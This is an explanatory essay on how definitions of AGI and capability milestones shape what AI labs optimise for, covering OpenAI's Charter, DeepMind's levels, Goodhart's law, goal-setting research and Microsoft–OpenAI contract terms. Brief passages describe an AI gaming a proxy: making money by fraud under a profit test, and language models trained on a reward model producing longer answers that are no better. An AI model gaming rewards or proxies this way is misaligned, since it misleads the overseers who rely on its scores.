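# How the choice of capability milestone shapes what AI labs optimize for

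## What counts as a capability milestone, and which ones AI labs have named

A capability milestone is a stated level of AI ability that an organisation treats as a goal or a turning point. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with broad ability at or above the human level. OpenAI built its mission statement around AGI, and Google DeepMind has published two frameworks for measuring progress towards it. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have each proposed their own term. The definitions differ enough that a system could count as AGI at one company and fall well short at another.

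The term "AGI" is older than most of these companies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and then to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Gubrud described systems usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, so the idea of AI as a substitute for workers was there from the start. Goertzel's circle used the term more as a name to rally around, at a time when people who talked about building thinking machines risked ridicule. In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term had since steered trillions of dollars in investment while its meaning drifted.

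### Goals, measurements and triggers

Companies use milestones as public goals, as measurements, and as legal or policy triggers, and much of the confusion about AGI comes from mixing up these uses. A public goal gives staff, investors and the public an idea of what a company is trying to build, and it can do this even if it is vague. A measurement needs a set of tasks, a group of people to compare the system with, and a pass mark. A legal or policy trigger changes someone's rights or duties once a system reaches a stated level, so it also needs someone with the authority to decide when the system has reached it.

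OpenAI has used AGI as both a goal and a trigger. AGI is the subject of the company's mission, and under an earlier agreement, if OpenAI's board had found that AGI had arrived, Microsoft's licence would not have covered the technology. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous abilities, defines a much more specific trigger. A model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity when it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. People can disagree about whether a model meets that description, but it is specific enough that they know what they are disagreeing about. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the company limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group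 of trusted testers.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend and what is good for those affected. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing somebody wants, such as an exam mark in place of knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards behaviour that scored well. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traced reinforcement learning to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Nobody could write down every rule for answering questions, so Turing suggested building a "child machine" and having a teacher give it rewards and punishments.

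Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI, once proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) approves of the test's emphasis on complex, many-step tasks but warns that targeting only profit could bring alignment risks. Profit is a proxy for useful enterprise, and an AI that made the money through fraud would score as well as one that ran an honest business. Reinforcement learning on that score would push a model towards whichever was easier. This argument applies only if a lab trains on the test. Whether labs do train towards the milestones they announce is a separate question, and some announcements may merely describe what a company would have built anyway.

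### OpenAI's Charter and its five levels

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This milestone is labour-centric, because a system reaches it by doing paid human work at least as well as people do. OpenAI has published newer principles, but journalists and critics still cite this definition first.

OpenAI also uses a second definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* repeats the company's mission statement but defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this wording creates its own problem because it doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools and memory. A system that gives brilliant advice but cannot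 complete a job unaided might meet the second definition but not the first.

In July 2024 OpenAI gave its staff a scale of five levels, which Bloomberg reported and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described:

1. chatbots of the kind already on sale;
2. problem solving at a human level;
3. agents, meaning systems that take actions;
4. AI that can aid in invention;
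5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Executives reportedly told employees that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, which they took to mean solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. Goldman pointed out that AGI is not on the list. An outsider could not tell whether OpenAI would declare AGI at Level 4, at Level 5 or later.

The published descriptions also don't specify how well a system must perform to reach each level. Axios reported that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. That could reasonably count as aiding in invention, but so could a far weaker system's finding the right reference for a chemist. The lower levels also describe kinds of ability, while the top level describes a quantity of labour, the output of a whole organisation, which brings the scale back close to the Charter.

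### What the Charter wording leaves open

Almost every word in the Charter's definition must be made more precise before anyone could measure whether an AI system meets it. "Humans" might mean an average adult, the typical person in a given job or the best in the field. Morris and colleagues judged that OpenAI's labour-replacement threshold best matches AI performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That is a demanding reading, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a percentile.

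The word "outperform" doesn't account for cost. A system that drafts better contracts than a solicitor but costs twenty times as much outperforms the solicitor on quality, yet few firms would use it. A model's cost is also hard to state, because it depends on how the tester sets the model up. When the ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra through one benchmark under twelve combinations of settings, the cost ranged from about $17,000 to about $50,000, and the most expensive run produced one of the lowest scores.

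"Economically valuable" is partly a judgement about society. Johnson told Information Age that what counts depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the phrase places economic productivity above care or ethical judgement. Morris and colleagues raised a milder version of this worry. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may show up in economic figures indirectly, through book sales or a good chief executive, but it is unclear whether economic value captures all of intelligence. They also made the practical objection that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it. A model might be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, and it is unclear whether that job counts under the Charter.

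Physical work is the largest gap. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so on a plain reading they belong in the total. Morris and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's closure of its robotics research division in 2021 that the company did not intend to include such work. That evidence was thin at the time and is weaker now, since robots were one of the announced topics of a long podcast interview that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in September 2026.

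Then there is "most". Suppose an economy with only three kinds of work, in these invented proportions:

| Kind of work | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Physical | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Expert | 20% | 25% | 45% |

A system meets the definition if the kinds of work at which it outperforms people make up more than half of all work. A system that outperforms people only at office work scores 55% when work is measured by number of tasks, so it counts as AGI. The same system scores 30% by hours and 25% by wages, well short of the threshold.

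If physical work is excluded, the system also passes by hours, because office work makes up 30 of the remaining 55 points, or about 55%. It still fails by wages, with 25 of 70 points, or about 36%. Whether this system is AGI by the hours measure therefore depends on whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

The choice of weights also changes which abilities are worth adding. A lab that counts tasks could stop after office work. A lab that weights tasks by wages would want expert work first, because that adds 45 points at once, and would then need either of the other two kinds to get past half. The wage shares would also change over time. If AI made office work cheap, office wages would presumably fall, and so would office work's share of total wages. A system that had passed the halfway mark could then fall below it because of its own effect on wages.

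Small changes in wording cause similar problems. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) restates OpenAI's definition as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work "as well as or better than" humans. The change to "all" makes the test much harder, while the change to "as well as or better than" makes it slightly easier. The office-only system fails this version however the work is counted.

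### Definitions built on human abilities

Morris and colleagues at DeepMind tried to define AGI without relying on economic value. They examined nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of mechanism, and cover both breadth and depth. It should include mental tasks, such as learning new skills, but not require physical ones. It should count a system's potential without requiring deployment. It should also use tasks that people value in a broad sense, and mark several stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

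"Levels of AGI", a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by generality and performance. It separates narrow systems from general ones and compares their performance with that of adults who already have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, the comparison includes only fluent English speakers. Level 0 is no AI. Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI as of September 2023.

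The grid is useful for sorting other people's definitions. Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits the Competent level, while OpenAI's definition fits Virtuoso, two levels higher. One person who says "AGI" may therefore mean performance at the median, while another means the top 1%. But the grid still leaves "most" unclear, because a general rating depends on performance over "most" cognitive tasks and the paper contains no list of tasks and no weights.

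In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and including Legg and Morris, partly filled that gap. They divided cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, have a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile of ten scores would show that a system is poor at learning even if it is superb at reasoning.

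The comparison group has changed, though, from skilled adults in the 2023 grid to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education in the 2026 proposal. That is a much lower standard for most specialised tasks. For example, it is easier to beat the median adult at reading a contract than to beat the median lawyer. The proposal also depends on tests that did not yet exist. Its designers found large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them. They also excluded alignment because they counted it among a system's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, so a perfect profile would not show whether anyone should trust the system.

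*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, mostly at universities and safety organisations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It reduces this to a single score by adapting tests designed for people across ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard map of human abilities in intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with a severe deficit in storing long-term memories.

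Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but equal weights still influence what a lab would optimize for. A lab trying to raise its score would gain as much from repairing memory as from an equal improvement in mathematics, regardless of what customers were paying for. The wording of OpenAI's Charter would encourage nearly the opposite. People can also check whether a system meets the Hendrycks definition, which they have never been able to do with OpenAI's.

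### Powerful AI and two kinds of superintelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and wrote instead about "powerful AI" in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, can pursue a task alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at many times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Most of the promised benefit is in science and medicine.

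In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg used the title phrase for AI that knows its user deeply and helps with that person's own goals, including being "a better friend to those you care about". He contrasted this with the view of others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. The letter sets no test or level of ability. The closest thing to a measure in it may be how many people have such an assistant and how much of the day they spend with it. Zuckerberg expected people to interact with devices such as smart glasses throughout the day.

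At Microsoft, Suleyman proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, which he defined as AI that exceeds human abilities but stays within set limits, serves people and concentrates on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. OpenAI's Charter instead requires a system to be "highly autonomous", so a more independent system comes closer to the Charter's goal but may move further from Suleyman's.

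*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of those who claim to be building it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. Meta's definition fits this criticism well, since the company sells glasses and earns its money from people's attention. OpenAI's Charter fits it less well, because OpenAI had no commercial product in 2018. The ten-domain score also has academic sponsors with no obvious product to promote. Hanna and Bender's stronger point is that the term has no precise meaning, and industry leaders soon agreed.

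### The "AGI era" of September 2026

In the summer of 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was more dismissive in an interview for the first episode of the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September 2026. According to Information Age, he described AGI as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance.

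Two days after that date, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked if this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use freely. The following Monday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

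Altman and Brockman disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both thought current models were at or near the level many people had in mind for AGI, and neither attached any formal consequence to saying so. Judging by the timing, the end of the contractual trigger probably made it easier to talk this way. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, doubted that the term meant so little to OpenAI, which he thinks needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

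*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September by the AGI Society, a research association, compares Astra with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed. It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. The proposed tests include Turing's imitation game; the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

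Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the imitation game, the society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports top scores with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra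 needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public.

Which score counts again depends on the definition. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in memory and tools, which favours the higher score, though they concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness around it. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games under the standard conditions. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It declined to call Astra AGI on either score because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable.

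The AGI Society raised a complication that none of the definitions addresses. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The society counted this as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not as evidence that Astra is AGI. The Charter's definition uses the plural "systems", and OpenAI has never specified whether one of them has to do most of the work alone.

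## How a target changes what an organisation works on

A definition of AGI changes what a lab builds only if somebody acts on it, such as a manager who moves researchers between projects or an investor who pays for one kind of progress. Economists have long studied a similar problem in ordinary jobs, where an employer can measure only some parts of the work. The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its main examples is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and drill the basic skills on the test instead.

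### A model with two tasks

The model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it and decides how to divide effort among tasks. In a simple version with two tasks, the agent puts effort e₁ into one that the principal can measure, such as teaching arithmetic for a test, and effort e₂ into one that is hard to measure, such as encouraging curiosity. Each unit of effort brings the agent a reward, b₁ for the first task and b₂ for the second. The principal has no measurement on which to base a bonus for the second task, so b₂ stands for whatever else makes the agent care about that task, such as professional pride.

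Effort also costs the agent something:

cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + g·e₁·e₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last. The number g lies between −1 and 1 and describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, work on one task makes the other more costly, as when both draw on the same hours. The agent picks the efforts that make total reward, b₁e₁ + b₂e₂, exceed the cost by as much as possible. At that point a little more effort on either task would cost exactly as much as it brings in:

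b₁ = e₁ + g·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + g·e₁

Multiplying the lower equation by g and subtracting it from the upper one removes e₂ and leaves b₁ − g·b₂ = e₁(1 − g²). Therefore

e₁ = (b₁ − g·b₂)/(1 − g²)

and, by the same steps,

e₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁)/(1 − g²).

When g is positive, b₁ enters the formula for e₂ with a minus sign. A higher reward for the measured task therefore reduces effort on the unmeasured one, even though b₂ has stayed the same. With b₂ fixed at 0.2, doubling b₁ has these effects:

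| How the tasks interact | Efforts when b₁ = 0.2 | Efforts when b₁ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | e₁ = 0.133, e₂ = 0.133 | e₁ = 0.4, e₂ = 0 |
| They are independent (g = 0) | e₁ = 0.2, e₂ = 0.2 | e₁ = 0.4, e₂ = 0.2 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | e₁ = 0.4, e₂ = 0.4 | e₁ = 0.667, e₂ = 0.533 |

If the tasks compete, the agent triples the measured effort and stops the unmeasured work. Total effort still rises from 0.267 to 0.4, so a principal who looked only at total effort would see an improvement. Leaving pay aside, the principal is worse off if a unit of the unmeasured work is worth more than twice a unit of the measured work.

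This version assumes that the agent is free to divide the effort and that rewards rise in proportion to it. It also leaves out luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for noisy measurements, an agent who dislikes risk and a more general cost function, and they reached the same conclusion about the sign of g. The principal should reward the measured task less strongly than its value alone would suggest if the tasks compete, and more strongly if they help each other.

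They also described a case in which the best bonus is zero. Suppose the agent can shift attention freely between tasks, the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the agent will do some work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for the measured part then draws all the agent's attention away from the unmeasured part. They used this to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to observe. Another remedy is to split the job, giving one person the measurable tasks under strong incentives and somebody else the rest.

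The supporting evidence they cited was about how firms organise themselves. Among electronics companies, the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor of employing an in-house sales force rather than independent representatives. That fits the model, though nobody in that research observed effort shifting from one task to another.

In an AI lab, g is probably positive for anything that uses scarce computing power, because a chip running an experiment to raise a test score cannot run a safety evaluation at the same time. It could be negative where skills overlap, since a model that reasons better may also be easier to teach what its developers want. A milestone changes b₁ only if progress towards it brings somebody money, promotion or prestige.

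### Goodhart's law

In the two-task model, the measurement is accurate and the harm comes from neglecting everything else. A measure can also stop tracking what it was adopted to track. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

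Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways in which this happens.

The regressional variant can arise from noise alone. Suppose a lab tests many models, and each score is the model's true ability plus an independent random error. If ability and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with equal variance, half the variation in scores comes from ability, so on average half of a score's distance from the mean does too. A model that scores 2 points above the mean has an expected true ability 1 point above it. The top scorer still has the highest expected ability, and anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to overcome.

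The extremal variant appears when a search for high scores goes beyond the range in which people checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is faster than its makers designed it for. Profit may behave similarly, as it is a fair sign of satisfied customers among ordinary small businesses but a much poorer one among schemes that could pass Suleyman's money-making test.

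In the causal variant, someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a program trained to score answers may give higher scores to longer ones. Training a language model to raise that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

The adversarial variant involves other people or agents with their own goals. The usual example is a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Holmstrom and Milgrom cited a documented case from 1989, when a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

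*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one doesn't resemble what Goodhart had in mind. Both complaints seem fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories don't match the original law. Distinguishing the two is still useful in practice, because discounting a score for noise doesn't stop a teacher from handing out the answers.

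El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a measure depends heavily on how often the measure is wildly wrong. They studied how the correlation between score and goal changes when someone keeps only the highest-scoring options. If errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation weakens extremely slowly. If huge errors are much more common than that, it can turn negative, and chasing a higher score then makes the real outcome worse. As a rough guide for such cases, they calculated that when the measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99, it is unwise to select more narrowly than the top 14% of options. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

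A lab that keeps the best of a thousand training variants is ten times as selective as one that keeps the best of a hundred. We can't tell from the mathematics whether its errors are of the dangerous kind. Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results also assume that the error is independent of the goal, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to remove.

Goodhart's law applies to a measure only when someone is trying to change its value. The ten-faculty profile that Burnell and colleagues proposed could stay informative for years if labs merely reported it, but it could quickly become less informative if they trained models to score higher on it.

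### The quarrel over goals in firms

In hundreds of experiments by management researchers, people given a specific, difficult goal did better than people told only to do their best. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the leading figures in this research, concluded in 2006 that performance rises steadily with the difficulty of the goal, as long as the person is committed to it, is able to reach it and has no conflicting goals.

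In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accepted that goals are powerful but argued that managers over-prescribe them. They drew partly on experiments. In one, by Staw and Boettger (1990), students corrected a paragraph that contained errors of both grammar and content. Students told to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds than students given an explicit goal to fix one kind, a small example of the two-task model. In another experiment, people with difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality. In a third, people with a specific, difficult goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had only just missed it.

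The rest of the evidence came from company histories. Sears set its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and the staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford set out to build a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and went on sale in 1970. It met those targets with the Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Safety was not among the targets, and managers signed off on checks that nobody had performed.

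Locke and Latham replied that this case rested largely on anecdotes. On the misreporting experiment, they answered "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Their critics quoted that line in a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), and agreed that the finding was not typical. But they pointed out that most goal-setting experiments give participants no chance to cheat, so a shortage of such findings proves little. The critics have the better argument on this point. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a later experiment with 159 undergraduates in which difficult goals again led to more cheating, especially when several came in a row. Locke and Latham's objection is stronger for the company histories, which cannot show what Sears or Ford would have done without the targets.

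Both camps agree that specific, difficult goals change behaviour, and for AI milestones that matters more than their dispute about side effects. This suggests that a precise target, such as a certain test score by June, should influence a lab's work more than the Charter's "most economically valuable work", and should also cause more neglect of whatever it omits. This is an extrapolation, since most of the experiments gave individuals short tasks and a lab is a company with thousands of staff.

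### Whether AGI is a good goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field would choose better goals without AGI as its guiding one. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: a vague concept produces claims that nobody can refute, and researchers present open-ended exploration as if it had confirmed a hypothesis.
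- Presuming value-neutrality: a choice about what is worth having passes for a technical one.
- Goal lottery: luck or incentives, instead of merit, decide which goals a field adopts. Their examples include OpenAI's economic definition and the chase for top benchmark scores.
- Generality debt: researchers appeal to a system's generality in order to put off deciding what it is for. The paper counts eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning.
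- Normalized exclusion: the people whom AI affects, and experts from other fields, get little say in the goals.

They recommend specific goals, many of them, and wider participation in choosing them.

One reply is that the field could define AGI better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, but they argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many, and that the term now carries so much cultural weight that careful definitions won't curb the hype. The ten-domain score that Hendrycks and colleagues published later that year shows that a checkable definition is possible, but it doesn't address the objection to having only one goal.

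Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose many specific goals in place of AGI, but research on firms points to a weakness in this remedy. Specific goals narrow people's attention, and people with several goals tend to concentrate on one, often the easiest to measure. A field with many precise goals might therefore focus on the few with good benchmarks. For anyone who insists on a single overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

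Another defence of AGI is that its vagueness is useful, because people who would never agree on a definition can still join the same company or fund the same data centre. In January 2025, at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son told President Trump to expect AGI within the presidential term, as Hendrix (2025) recounts in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* The project could go ahead without anyone settling what Son meant. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly accept this argument, allowing that strong consensus can be crucial for collective action, as on climate change.

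But coordination is valuable only if the shared direction is a good one, and many researchers have doubts about this one. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The Stargate launch doesn't show that the word "AGI" attracted the money. Investors who expected large profits from data centres might have paid for them whatever the goal was called.

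### Steering or labelling

Critics of AGI tend to make two conflicting claims about its influence on labs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the economic definition "helps guide the engineering decisions of OpenAI", but they don't identify a decision that it changed. In the interview with Hendrix, their co-author Margaret Mitchell described AGI as a narrative that lets powerful people advance the technology they already wanted. On her account, the milestone is closer to a label for work the lab would have done anyway because of revenue, rivalry with other labs and technical opportunity. If it is only a label, rewriting the definition would have little effect beyond the lab's press releases.

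The most direct evidence that a milestone steers a lab's work would be a change of definition followed by a change of budget, with no market shift to explain both. Comparison with a lab that kept its old milestone would help rule out a market shift. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab replaces a labour-centric milestone with one about scientific discovery, and the share of its computing power used for science rises from 10% to 25% over the next year. If the comparison lab's share rose from 10% to 20% in the same year, the new milestone could explain about 5 of the 15 points. Even those 5 are doubtful, because executives may settle the budget privately before announcing a goal to match it.

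It is easier to tell what effect a target had when outsiders imposed it. Ordóñez and colleagues describe how General Motors, which had 28.2% of the American market in 2002, set itself a target of 29%. Executives wore pins with the number on them, and the company expanded its interest-free loans while losing money on each vehicle. But falling sales might have led to the same discounts without the target. The American housing department, by contrast, set lending goals for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It raised the share of mortgage purchases that had to serve certain low-income groups from 14% to at least 20%. A later change in lending is easier to attribute to that target, especially if lenders without such goals behaved differently. For AI labs, the nearest equivalents are terms that an investor or a regulator insists on.

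It would also be hard to explain, on the labelling view, why a lab turned down a profitable product because the product did nothing for the milestone, or why its internal targets named the milestone. According to Quartz, Google and LinkedIn manage staff through "objectives and key results", a system of specific and deliberately difficult targets. A company's definition of AGI could influence daily work if it shaped targets of that kind or decided anyone's bonus. It would have much less influence if it appeared only in speeches.

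People also tend to ease off once they reach a target. *Goals Gone Wild* cites a study of New York taxi drivers who aimed for a fixed sum each day, and so went home early when it rained and fares were plentiful. If AGI had been such a target for OpenAI, something should have changed once its leaders thought they had reached it. But in September 2026, Brockman and Altman attached no consequence to having reached it. This is modest evidence that AGI had become a label rather than a target by then, but much weaker evidence about 2018, when OpenAI had no product revenue to shape its work.

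A milestone can also change a lab's priorities gradually, through the people it attracts. Someone who wants to automate office work and someone who wants to cure diseases may apply to different labs because of what those labs say they are building, and ten years later they may be setting the budgets. Comparing spending one year before and one year after a new definition of the milestone would miss this effect.

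## Milestones written into contracts and investment deals

A milestone has the clearest consequences when two companies write it into a contract, because reaching it then changes who may use a technology and who pays whom. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI depended on whether AGI had arrived. During that time the companies changed the definition of AGI, who would judge it and how much was at stake, and then apparently dropped the milestone. In February 2026 Amazon promised OpenAI a further $35 billion on terms that included a milestone it did not disclose.

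Much of this history appears in the companies' announcements and in exhibits from a lawsuit. Accounts of the 2023 agreement and of what happened inside the later negotiations come mostly from journalists citing unnamed sources.

| Microsoft–OpenAI terms | Who declares AGI | Who can object | What lapses at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Nobody, in public accounts | Microsoft's claim to new technology |
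| 2023 (press reports) | OpenAI | Microsoft, if OpenAI relies on the profit test | As in 2019; the effect of the profit test is unclear |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | OpenAI | A panel of experts | Exclusivity, revenue sharing, access to research methods |
| April 2026 | No announced role | No announced role | Nothing announced |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI said that it needed capital for computing power and that the obvious way to get it, building a product, "would mean changing our focus". It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and the deal did not cover AGI.

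This matched how OpenAI already talked to investors. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an August 2018 term sheet with a large warning box at the top, in which OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play "in a post-AGI world". When Altman emailed the term sheet to Elon Musk, he wrote that he did not plan to take any equity, but might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI. People at OpenAI seem to have sincerely believed that ordinary investment terms would stop making sense once AGI arrived, however the company later used the clause in bargaining.

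Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and supplied much of its early funding, later sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission. The trial made public the 2019 contract, which defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

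That is the Charter's wording with "systems" changed to "a system", which suggests that a single system must do most of the work by itself. A lawyer could still argue that a thousand cooperating models make up one system.

The definition otherwise has all the same gaps as the Charter, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, objects that a contract of this kind needs "something a little more concrete". That is true if a court has to apply the definition, but a vague trigger can work quite well if the contract names someone to decide, and here OpenAI's board decided. The vagueness favoured OpenAI because Microsoft would have had trouble proving the board wrong.

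Press accounts disagree about what Microsoft stood to lose. Fortune (2024) reported that its licence was "supposed to expire" once OpenAI achieved AGI, and Willison similarly describes Microsoft's rights as becoming void. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models. If the whole licence expired, Microsoft would have to stop using models it already had, such as GPT-3. Altman told Musk in 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of that model for its own products. If the licence only excluded AGI, OpenAI could withhold the new system without affecting Microsoft's existing products. OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits GeekWire's account better, since a licence for older technology need not end when something newer appears.

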